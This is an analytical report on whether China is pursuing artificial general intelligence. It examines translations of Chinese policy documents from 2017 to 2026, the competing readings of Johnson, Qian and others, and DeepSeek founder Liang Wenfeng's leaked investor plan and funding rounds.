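# Is China pursuing artificial general intelligence? The public evidence on its frontier AI development and the rules that constrain it

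## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at about human level or better. OpenAI, Anthropic and other American companies are openly working towards it. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, American politicians, executives and researchers have argued over whether China is doing the same and whether it aims to reach AGI before the United States. According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a 2026 article in Transformer, the belief that China is racing to get there first helped bring about the Biden administration's controls on exports of advanced chips to China, and American companies have cited it in arguing against regulation at home.

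### The terms

Whether China is pursuing AGI can depend on how a writer defines it. *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter in the annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, uses a strict definition. It describes AGI as at least matching people in every kind of thinking, and also as outdoing even the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different thresholds, because a system could equal the best people without surpassing them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) mentions scholars with a looser definition, who think AGI has already arrived. The Chinese term, tongyong rengong zhineng (通用人工智能), can also mean "general-purpose AI", so a quotation translated into English may make a stronger claim than the original.

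Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. These two ideas explain why some people see AGI as a race with a finishing line. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls their reasoning the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI does most AI research, human researchers no longer limit the pace, so whoever reaches that point with even a small lead pulls further ahead. The leader then uses its better AI to build better weapons and faster industry, until it can neutralise its rivals' defences with little loss to itself. Strategists call that position a decisive strategic advantage. People who expect AI to spread through the economy more the way electricity did have much less reason to care who reaches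 a milestone first.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose performance is at or near the best available at the time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the same Commission, puts the training compute of two leading 2025 models at 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 and 1.5 × 10^25 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, so the American model used about 33 times as much as the Chinese one. A model has open weights if its developer releases the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it. Most Chinese labs do this. The practice fits a little poorly with a race for exclusive advantage, though a lab that releases its weights can still withhold its training data and its next model.

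### Who "China" is

Six kinds of actor come under the name, and they decide different things.

- The Party leadership, meaning Xi Jinping and the Politburo, sets national priorities and could order a concentrated national effort.
- Ministries and central agencies turn those priorities into funding rounds, targets and rules. One of them, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), decides whether an AI service may open to the public.
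- Local governments hand out subsidies and computing resources. Luong reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half.
- Private companies choose their own research goals, within the rules and with whatever money and chips they can get.
- State-backed institutes choose which scientific approaches to pursue with largely public money, including some that no investor would fund.
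- The military decides which AI systems to develop and buy for its own use, such as unmanned vehicles and aids to command decisions.

They are not fully separate. The Commission says the Party has tightened its control of the state laboratory system since 2016, and the leadership summons private founders to meetings. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the AI company DeepSeek, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of his company's breakthrough in early 2025. Still, a founder's declaration or a Politburo communiqué is evidence about the organization it comes from. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from quoting one organization to prove something about the other.

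### Four claims

People who say China is "pursuing AGI" may mean any of four things, and evidence for the modest claims does not carry over to the ambitious ones.

The most modest claim is that some Chinese organisations aim at AGI. Founders' statements support it, more strongly when the company also spends on research with no product in sight. It counts against the claim when a company talks of AGI but moves its engineers onto applications. Hardly anyone disputes the claim. Transformer's article, though sceptical throughout, lists the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba among those who have voiced the ambition. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, a 2026 commentary, treats the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart.

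A stronger claim is that the state supports research towards AGI. Evidence for this would be public money, laboratories or computing time for work that explicitly seeks human-level generality. General enthusiasm for AI is not enough, and neither is a grant labelled "AGI". ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes a funding round in which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology listed "AGI" next to the metaverse and sought data centres with just 1,024 graphics chips each. If most spending labelled "AGI" is like this, the state supports AGI research mostly in name.

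Another claim is that the state treats AGI as a top priority. Testing this requires evidence of whether the state puts AGI ahead of other goals. A national target date for human-level AI would support the claim, as would a decision to move scarce chips from other users to one or two frontier laboratories. Plans that put spreading existing AI through factories and hospitals first would count against it, however large their budgets.

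The strongest claim is that the Chinese state is racing to reach AGI first, possibly through a secret project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing if the wish to reach AGI before others is the main driver of what it does in frontier AI. It adds that a racer will avoid rules that slow its own work and will try to slow its competitors. Signs of racing would therefore be pooled computing power, exemptions for frontier laboratories, tighter limits on publication and deadlines set in response to American progress. Evidence against it would be regulators who delay product launches, chips scattered among many owners and freely published models. A secret project could exist even if public policy looked relaxed, so a lack of public evidence counts against one only to the extent that outsiders could expect to detect it.

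A country can also compete hard in AI for goals other than AGI. The Brookings commentary describes Chinese companies as competing on efficiency, on adoption and on putting AI into physical products, while they are "also rushing to build world-class foundation models". A better general model helps with all three, so training one is weak evidence that a company is pursuing AGI.

### Who asserts a race, and who denies it

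The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the best-known call for a race in November 2024, when it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would get authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which marks them as a national priority in defence procurement.

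The chapter's evidence is about Chinese technology policy and AI in general, rather than AGI. The Commission describes Xi's drive for technological self-reliance, state research programmes going back to the Chinese atomic bomb of 1964, large investments in AI and a range of military uses. On AI models, its key finding is that the United States leads while China pursues "numerous government-led and ostensibly private efforts to develop advanced AI models". None of the key findings mentions a Chinese AGI programme. This is decent evidence that AI is a state priority and that the Chinese state can mobilise behind its priorities, but it does not show that China is racing to build AGI.

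Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, gave a different reason in an interview with Axios (2025). He argued that the United States had to be the first mover, that it should assume it could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and that it should not wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. This argument for acting before the evidence comes in holds under certain assumptions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out with illustrative payoffs. A country that races alone gets 4, and the one that holds back gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 2. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), so China's intentions barely matter.

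Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject that picture. In their view, racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and makes the other side more likely to start racing too. If they are right, a mistaken belief that China is racing could do serious harm, so the quality of the evidence matters a great deal.

American companies have also claimed there is a race, on even thinner evidence. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way and that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

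By March 2026 even a senior policy analyst at the Commission, Luong, was describing China differently. Luong separates AGI from China's "general AI", a term for broadly capable systems that serve development goals such as manufacturing productivity. In Luong's account, China is betting on widespread adoption and steady iteration, while the leading American laboratories have bet on ever more computing power. Luong leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or has adapted to a shortage of chips. That gap is important because a country short of chips might still want to race for AGI.

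Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at the University of Cambridge, goes further. In a chapter quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he writes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His evidence about China appears in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article he wrote with the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and regard today's methods as promising but probably inadequate, and that the top leaders have not made AGI a national target. By their account, state effort goes instead into adoption, through the AI+ Initiative, and there is no sign of investment on the scale of a Manhattan Project. They also point to work on a national AI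 law, a Chinese counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes and Premier Li's 2025 action plan for global AI governance.

The absence of a megaproject is the strongest of these items, because money and computing power on that scale are hard to hide completely. The point about advisers would be stronger if the article named some. The governance measures are little evidence either way, because a government can regulate chatbots and call for international cooperation while it pays for AGI research.

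The other half of Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument concerns who spread the story in America. The Transformer article, by one of his co-authors, traces it through congressional testimony, lobbying and defence contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, paid for a website that told Californians a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". The article grants that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), funded some of the institutions that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. All this helps explain why the story spread so easily, but it cannot show that the story is false.

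Rendall and colleagues reached a more careful version of the same view in October 2026. They think China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", and they warn that the American narrative could push it into trying. They rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh and on ChinaTalk, and two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*. There are therefore fewer independent sceptics than the number of sceptical publications suggests.

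In April 2025, ChinaTalk published a staged debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic", which is a good baseline because it gives the Believer serious arguments. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, especially on government policy. It found no clear evidence that senior policymakers expected AGI soon, no central project to build it, and a very wide funding gap between Chinese and American laboratories. The Believer's best point was that DeepSeek's success had brought new money and political attention, though most of that was going into applications. ChinaTalk also criticized the question for treating China as a single actor, when some founders hope to build AGI and officials want practical results.

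The ChinaTalk debate was about whether Chinese actors were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will likely surpass people in essentially every cognitive field within years rather than decades. A government could fail this strict test and still fund AGI research, for example if it saw AGI as a worthwhile project for the 2040s. The verdict is therefore relevant to the claims that AGI is China's top priority and that China is racing to build it, but much less relevant to whether the state supports the research.

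ChinaTalk also limited the debate to China's intent, leaving aside whether it could succeed, and noted that the debate reflected early 2025 and might become outdated. It considered the sign of change to watch for to be the government or major investors radically centralising resources while their public tone shifted. About a year later, Transformer still reported no concerted government move to centralise computing power.

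## How Chinese government documents speak of general AI

A new phrase in a Chinese Party or government document matters more the further it gets in the policy process. Typically the leadership puts the phrase into a plan or the published summary of a meeting (the "readout"), and Party newspapers explain it to officials. A ministry then writes a programme with tasks and figures, provinces and cities issue their own measures, and finally someone allocates money, land or computing time. At every stage officials choose which parts of the original to carry forward. If a phrase appears only in the leadership's documents, nobody has had to commit resources to it.

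Companies often respond to government signals before the funding arrives. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's newest Five-Year Plan, Charles Sun of Yale gives the example of Zhipu AI. The company adapted its models to Chinese-made chips before the plan was final because it needed that compatibility to win public-sector contracts. The finance ministry had also proposed a 20% price advantage for domestic products when officials compare bids. A signal about general AI could work in the same way, but a company can tell much more easily whether it is using Chinese chips than whether it is exploring general AI.

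### One phrase, two meanings

The term tongyong rengong zhineng is hard to follow through these documents because tongyong can mean either "general" or "general-purpose". Researchers use the whole phrase as the usual Chinese term for AGI. *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey in a Chinese automation journal, puts the English words "Artificial general intelligence, AGI" in brackets after the Chinese phrase.

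Industry analysts sometimes use the term more loosely. In April 2025 the China Center for Information Industry Development (中国电子信息产业发展研究院, 2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, published a report on the "tongyong rengong zhineng industry". The institute measured the global state of that industry by the market for large language models, which it valued at US$1.59 billion in the starting year and expected to grow by 79.8% a year. The term must therefore cover models that companies were already selling.

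Translators have disagreed about which sense the government intends. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, take it to mean AGI. In the CSET interview *Chinese Artificial General Intelligence*, they put the Chinese term first on their list of misconceptions about the subject. Their critics prefer "general-purpose AI", at least for the older documents. Dictionary definitions can't resolve the disagreement, because the English phrase "artificial general intelligence" doesn't literally mean human-level AI either, and acquired that sense through use. The meaning has to be inferred from the context in each document.

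### The 2017 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. The plan contains a disputed phrase, 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, which Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, translates as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025), he takes the phrase as evidence that general intelligence was a core research target from the beginning.

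In the Chinese phrase, "general" could modify either "artificial intelligence" or "mathematical models", so the phrase could also mean general-purpose mathematical models for AI. On either reading, it names a topic for theoretical research. Johnson's second quotation from the plan, about AI with "strong generalization capabilities", is weaker evidence. In machine learning, generalization (泛化, a different Chinese word from tongyong) is a model's ability to do well on data it did not see in training, which even a narrow system such as a spam filter needs.

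The plan's targets are more informative than either phrase. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) lists targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and none of them includes general AI. By 2025 the State Council wanted some Chinese AI technologies to lead the world and the core AI industry to exceed 400 billion yuan. By 2030 it wanted China to be the world's primary centre of AI innovation, with a core industry above 1 trillion yuan and major breakthroughs in brain-inspired, autonomous, hybrid and swarm intelligence. The drafters were evidently willing to include speculative research in the 2030 targets, which would have been the obvious place to commit the country to AGI. CSET therefore reads a lot into one research topic when it says the plan contains an AGI goal.

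The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed up with a three-year action plan for 2018 to 2020. According to DigiChina's *Translation* of that document, it focused on integrating AI with manufacturing, so general AI was not the focus at this stage either. The people who translated the 2017 plan disagreed about how much weight to give even the plan as a whole. In DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, one view was that it was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot", while another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by the people who wrote it.

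### From the Politburo to the cities, 2023

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo's readout of a meeting on the economy called on officials to attach importance to developing tongyong rengong zhineng, build an environment for innovation and guard against risks. The phrase now had a place in a statement from the top of the political system, but the readout did not define it. The timing does little to show whether the phrase meant general-purpose AI or AGI, because ChatGPT was a general-purpose product available to millions of people and also the reason many of them had started to talk about AGI.

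The industry ministry's use of the phrase suggests modest ambitions. ChinaTalk noted that the ministry's funding round for "AGI" asked for data centres of only 1,024 graphics chips. If each chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a good rate for the best Nvidia chips on sale in China in 2023, one such centre would need roughly 14 months to train Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, based on Luong's estimate of that model's training compute. It would need nearly 39 years to train xAI's Grok 4. The ministry would surely have asked for more chips if it had thought it was paying for human-level AI, although 1,024 are plenty for research on new methods or for adapting existing models.

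Beijing's city government went further in May 2023 with a set of measures to promote "general artificial intelligence". By Johnson's account, the city proposed to pool computing power from several cloud providers, create open training datasets and pay for research on the algorithms of large models. It also wanted platforms for evaluating general AI, and applications in government, medicine, finance and self-driving cars. Most of these measures support large models, and the title uses the phrase in its broad sense. But one item is about "exploring new paths toward AGI" (探索通用人工智能新路径) through embodied and brain-inspired systems. That item would make little sense if the phrase meant only large models, so the document seems to use it in both senses.

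Johnson calls the measures the first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable. That description seems fair for the item on new paths but too generous for the part about self-driving cars.

In other documents, the broad meaning of "general AI" fits better. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a "general artificial intelligence" competition in "innovation application" for more than 120 enterprises and opened a centre for integrating general AI with industry. Days later Anhui province and a national computing association held a similar contest with over 300 teams, and the winners could get financing, promotion and in some cases multimillion-dollar subsidies if they set up locally. At this level the term was tied to funding, but the money mainly served to attract local business. Shanghai's call for projects in April 2025 was closer to research. It divided general AI into embodied, scientific,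 spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

### A Politburo lecture and the AI+ opinions, 2025

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures the leadership and Xi then gives instructions. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group on China and technology, considers this the most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence with China's top leaders. Qian's 2026 guest post for ChinaTalk, *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, reports that Zheng thinks AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to what it finds.

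At the lecture, the leadership listened to someone who takes AGI seriously, but it is less clear what they heard, because Qian describes Zheng's views in general and does not quote the briefing. Xi's published remarks were about seizing the initiative in AI, making advances in basic theory and building hardware and software that China controls. They did not mention AGI, as the RAND researcher Kyle Chan noted in a February 2026 analysis. *PLA Daily translation*, a post on the forum LessWrong introducing an article on AGI and warfare from the Chinese army's newspaper, cites Chan's finding against Johnson.

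Johnson reads the same session as "a tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". He argues that Xi asked for mastery of the whole technology, from theory and chips to models and governance, and that DeepSeek's success a few months earlier had made AGI look like a realistic extension of this. That is possible, but Xi would have asked for much the same things if he wanted the best possible industrial AI and had not considered AGI at all.

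The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 are the main policy for spreading AI through the economy. Johnson treats their targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035 as evidence that the leadership has made AGI integral to national planning. The first two call for more than 70% adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both with models no better than those of 2025, if they were cheap and reliable enough.

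Johnson also quotes much of the text, including passages on foundation models for science, "AI-native enterprises" and a new picture of people and machines governing society together. Some of this is ambitious, but none of the passages he quotes contains the words tongyong rengong zhineng. The connection to AGI comes from his own terms, "AGI-adjacent capabilities" and "applied AGI". He does something similar with an industry ministry meeting of June 2025, where officials discussed planning for general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and models for particular industries. Johnson concludes that AGI "had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy", although the word tongyong here describes a kind of product.

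### Twelve characters in the Five-Year Plan

In March 2026 the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets the government's priorities until 2030. Its wording has more authority than that of a plan for a single technology. The outline's phrase on general AI is 探索通用人工智能发展路径. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, gives this as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", although the Chinese has no word for "actively".

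These words end a sentence in which the planners encourage work on multimodal AI (which handles images and sound as well as text), AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence. In the next sentence, the planners call for developing general-purpose large models (通用大模型) in step with industry-specific models, and for using valuable applications to drive their deployment and improvement.

Qian gives most weight to this contrast. She accepts that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017, but argues that it no longer is, because the planners now treat general AI and general-purpose models as separate tracks. This is the best textual argument on the AGI side of the dispute. The planners want more done with general-purpose models, which already exist, but they are still looking for a path to general AI, which they would not need to do if the two were the same. However, the plan does not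 define general AI, so they may have meant systems somewhat broader than today's but well short of human level.

DigiChina's contributors disagree about how to translate the phrase, but their views of the policy are closer than their translations suggest. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reads the phrase as AGI. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, translates it as "general-purpose AI", but she too thinks Beijing is acknowledging AGI as a worthwhile pursuit for researchers. She takes the word "pathways" to mean a longer-term goal that leaves several years to get economic value from other kinds of AI.

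The city of Beijing used nearly the same wording in its 2023 measures, which called for exploring "new paths" where the national plan now has "development paths". This does not prove that the national drafters copied the city, but national policy can adopt phrases that a local government and its scientists have already tried out, just as local policy can adopt national ones.

The plan's other passages on AI are longer. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI, compared with six in the 2021 plan. A whole chapter covers the use of AI in factories, farming, schools, hospitals, elderly care and public administration. A separate box on the "AI+" initiative lists tasks under six headings, including forecasting the output of new energy sources, crop breeding, AI-equipped phones, tutoring and disaster relief.

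Counting lines is a crude method, because deployment involves nearly every ministry and each will want its own line, whereas a research aim can be important and short. A fairer comparison is with the plan's other long-range research, which is listed in a box. Under nuclear fusion, which is at least as uncertain as AGI, the plan lists tritium fuel, irradiation testing of materials, high-performance lasers, superconducting magnets and experiments with burning plasma. Under AI it lists chips, basic software, new model designs, interpretability and decision-making algorithms, and data governance and security, but not AGI. The nearest item is under brain science, where the plan proposes building a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" but gives no further detail.

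Chinese planners can write down the steps toward a distant technology when they take it seriously as a project, but they have not done so for AGI. Perhaps they could not, since researchers disagree about the route to AGI far more than fusion physicists disagree about theirs, and "exploring pathways" may be an honest description. That would explain the missing steps, but not why the box's AI entry includes interpretability and leaves out general AI altogether.

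The planners' call for feasibility studies of "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters could matter more to AGI than the phrase itself, because frontier training would need such clusters. But in the same paragraph they also call for lower computing costs for small and medium-sized companies, and a feasibility study is not yet a decision to build.

Later documents have added little. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets out the current year's tasks, contains nothing on AGI. On 31 July, Chongqing's municipal government (重庆市人民政府, 2026) set headline targets in its *15th Five-Year AI Development Plan* for an "intelligent economy" with a core industry above 250 billion yuan by 2030, and for more than 90% uptake of new AI devices and agents. The uptake figure matches the national AI+ target. Chongqing is only one city, but its plan shows which parts of national policy a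 local government turns into numerical targets.

### Three readings of the record

Johnson offers the most ambitious interpretation, that AGI is a top-priority project within an increasingly centralised system of technology planning. He argues that frontier research and deployment belong to a single strategy, in which deployment brings growth and political legitimacy while breakthroughs give China sovereign control of general intelligence. He is right that a long chapter on hospitals and factories does not prove indifference to AGI. His best evidence is that Beijing's city government and central ministries backed an institute for general AI in 2020, well before ChatGPT, and that the 2023 measures followed.

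It is difficult to say what document would count against Johnson's argument, because once deployment counts as a pillar of an AGI strategy, almost any Chinese AI policy confirms that there is one. *PLA Daily translation* makes the related criticism that Johnson never adequately addresses the ambiguity of the Chinese phrase, and that much of his evidence fits "general-purpose AI" better. Johnson also cites the head of Alibaba, who called AGI a certainty, as evidence of what the Party-state now believes, which treats a company's view as the government's.

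Johnson's reading cannot easily explain why a top priority would have no target date, no technical programme and no place in the annual work report. Secrecy might explain these omissions, but Johnson can't easily argue that the government is keeping the priority out of its published documents when his case rests on those documents revealing it.

Qian argues that Beijing is "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". In her account, scientists with their own ideas about AGI, most of them involving robots and the physical world, present their research as a contribution to official goals such as AI+, and their language gradually reaches top officials. This explains the Five-Year Plan well, since the plan mentions AGI once, as something to explore, and focuses on deployment. It also explains why the term is missing from the work report, since a government that is only curious about AGI doesn't need results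 from it this year.

Her evidence for influence is weaker than it looks. Besides Zheng's lecture, she relies on similarities between the plan and what leading scientists had been saying. She connects the plan's "swarm intelligence", for example, with a 2025 speech on AGI by Ya-qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. But the State Council's 2017 targets already included swarm intelligence, so the drafters could have taken it from there. And if AGI-minded scientists had been winning over the leadership by April 2025, one might expect Xi's remarks that month to reflect it. "Curiosity" could also describe either a government that pays for several serious AGI laboratories or one that allows a professor to insert a phrase into a plan, and Qian's reading does not establish which China resembles.

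In official documents, tongyong rengong zhineng may mean little more than broadly capable AI. That reading fits the 2017 plan, the provincial competitions and the research institute that measured the "industry" by sales of language models. It would also explain why officials were so relaxed about a technology that some American executives expect to transform the world within a few years, since the officials were talking about something else. But it cannot explain the references to paths toward general AI. Both Beijing in 2023 and the national planners in 2026 used the phrase for something that large models had not yet delivered, and Beijing looked for it in brain-inspired and embodied systems.

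The meaning of the phrase has probably shifted, and different officials still use it differently. The broad reading is the better one for 2017 and Qian's is better for 2026. On the documents alone, Qian's reading is also the best description of the government's attitude, provided that "curious" implies nothing about how much it is spending. Johnson's reading would become much more plausible if a ministry acted on the Five-Year Plan's twelve characters with a budget, a deadline and a large share of the country's chips.

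Qian warns against relying too heavily on official vocabulary and advises watching what Chinese laboratories can do and how they do it. The laboratories can automate their own research without mentioning AGI or recursive self-improvement, because better coding tools are useful whatever one believes about where they lead.

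## Companies that say they are building AGI

The founders of China's AI companies talk about AGI far more freely than its officials do. Such talk is easy and helps them raise money and hire researchers, so it needs to be checked against choices that involve sacrifice, such as turning down profits or declining to build products. Outsiders have the most evidence to check for DeepSeek. In 2026 it took outside money for the first time, and what appears to be a long record of its founder's pitch to investors leaked.

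### Liang Wenfeng's plan

Liang made his fortune with High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm. He founded DeepSeek in 2023 and explained why in a May interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He said that the new company's models had no direct connection with finance, and that AGI was probably one of the hardest things his team could attempt next. Reuters notes that DeepSeek rejected outside capital for years afterwards.

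The fullest account of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's plan comes from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting with potential investors. Feng (2026), in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, dates the meeting to May 2026. The transcript went viral in July. DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it reported on the leak (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*).

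The general message is supported by reporting from before the leak. About a month earlier, *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cited a source who said that Liang had repeatedly told investors he was committed to AGI, and that DeepSeek cared only about making its models more intelligent. The details of the plan are less certain because they come from the leaked text and from collections of quotations such as elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), which warns that some of the wording may differ from the original.

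In those quotations, Liang compares the route to AGI to a staircase. The step for 2025 was chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The step for 2026 is agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks. Continual learning comes next. A human employee gets better at a job over time, but someone has to give today's models all the relevant context for every task. Liang considers supplying all that context nearly impossible, and says this is why AI cannot yet replace employees. He acknowledges that nobody has found a good method for continual learning.

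After that, Liang expects a "gradual singularity" (渐进的奇点), when models can do everything people can, including developing more advanced AI. He puts embodied AI last. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a close reading of the leaked minutes, attributes this order to his belief that self-improving AI will solve the problem of acting in the physical world. Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's lecturer, by contrast treats sensing and acting as part of AGI itself.

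In the plan, Liang also rules out major work on video generation, 3D generation and world models, which predict how an environment will change, because he thinks they have little to do with the upper limit of intelligence. He treats hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a product problem rather than a priority. These choices are better evidence of his aims than the word "AGI" because they mean passing up a product that other Chinese companies sell and giving low priority to a problem that customers complain about.

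Little of this sounds like a race for lasting dominance. In 机构调研记's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), a summary of the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek will not release a weaker model while keeping a stronger one for itself. He also predicts that if AI comes to make up 10% of human GDP, history will abandon anyone who tries to keep those gains. ChinaTalk's writers thought he did not sound as if he were racing against time. His researchers rarely work overtime and can spend about half of their working hours on projects they choose. The writers also noted that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour meeting.

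Outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's promise about in-house models. The company may also find it hard to keep, because Liang wants the next model to be useful to his own developers first and to everyone else second. DeepSeek would then have, at least briefly, a better model than any it had released.

### Who paid for DeepSeek, and on what terms

DeepSeek closed its first outside funding round in June 2026 at about 51 billion yuan, or roughly $7.5 billion. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) lists about 20 billion yuan from Liang himself, the biggest investor, about 10 billion from Tencent and about 5 billion from the battery maker CATL. A Chinese article translated by Sinocism (2026) adds NetEase, JD.com and IDG Capital at 3 billion yuan each.

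DeepSeek never announced its valuation. The best evidence is a stock-exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker with a small indirect stake. A fund in which Korrun's subsidiary had invested paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek. *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around 52 billion* (Baptista, 2026) uses these figures to derive a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treats this as the valuation after the new investment, but Jiang's source put the post-investment valuation at about 400 billion yuan. According to a longer Reuters text carried by WDEZ, the filings do not show whether the fund bought new or existing shares. The 350.88 billion yuan figure is therefore the valuation implied by one transaction, and the round's official valuation could differ.

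DeepSeek's investors accepted unusual terms. According to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*, they had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek directly. They got no voting rights and cannot sell for five years. In return, according to Sun (2026), they receive preferential financial information and priority in later funding rounds.

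The one exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, a state fund that invested directly, can vote and is free to sell earlier. TrendForce (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reports that it invested 1 billion yuan, as do Sun and Sinocism. That figure is almost certainly rounded up from the roughly 980 million yuan given in 郑's later report. Either amount is about 2% of the round and, at the price implied by Korrun's filing, would have bought less than 0.3% of the company, too little to sway a majority vote. A private shareholders' agreement could still give the fund a veto or access to information, and the state can put pressure on a company in many ways without owning any of it.

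Before the round closed, the press expected the state to play a much larger role than it did. The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round* described DeepSeek as becoming a "state-backed national champion" and reported that the state's main chip investment fund would lead the round, but Liang led it himself.

State-linked investors played a bigger part in the second round. DeepSeek suspended the talks in July. Fan and Li say this was partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports about his comments. DeepSeek later resumed the talks and raised about 105.5 billion yuan, around twice its original target. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地* (刘, 2026) gives a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan and reports that state capital made up 27% of the money, which would be about 28 billion yuan. *【ＡＩ】DeepSeek據報募資1055億元，最新估值或達6078億元* (經濟通, 2026) gives a valuation of 607.8 billion. Company records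 show that the new investors' partnership holds 17.265% of DeepSeek, so if all the money went through it, the valuation would be about 611 billion.

These investors, including China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities, did not get votes either. 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄* reports that some state investors stayed out because they would not invest through the partnership. DeepSeek apparently chose to forgo their money rather than change its structure. IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* cites an estimate that Liang still holds about 67% of the company, directly and indirectly, and he also controls the firm that manages the new partnership.

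In the second round, state-linked investors put about 28 billion yuan into DeepSeek, whose founder tells investors that AGI is its main line of work. This is some evidence that the state supports AGI research, but a telecoms operator might want a stake simply because it expects to sell DeepSeek's models to its own customers.

### A research lab with growing sales

Liang told investors that DeepSeek was already selling its services, but that sales were not its goal and a full shift to business was still far off. He said a few people can run the paid service with no sales staff or customer support. According to ChinaTalk, DeepSeek put so little effort into its consumer products that it considered closing them in 2025.

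It has also given up revenue on its flagship model, V4. The company first set the price high because it feared too much demand, then cut it by 75%. The Decoder reports that this discount is now permanent for the Pro version. Liang said that staff cheered in the company chat and that competitors would not be cheering. The cut was generous, but it also helped the company compete.

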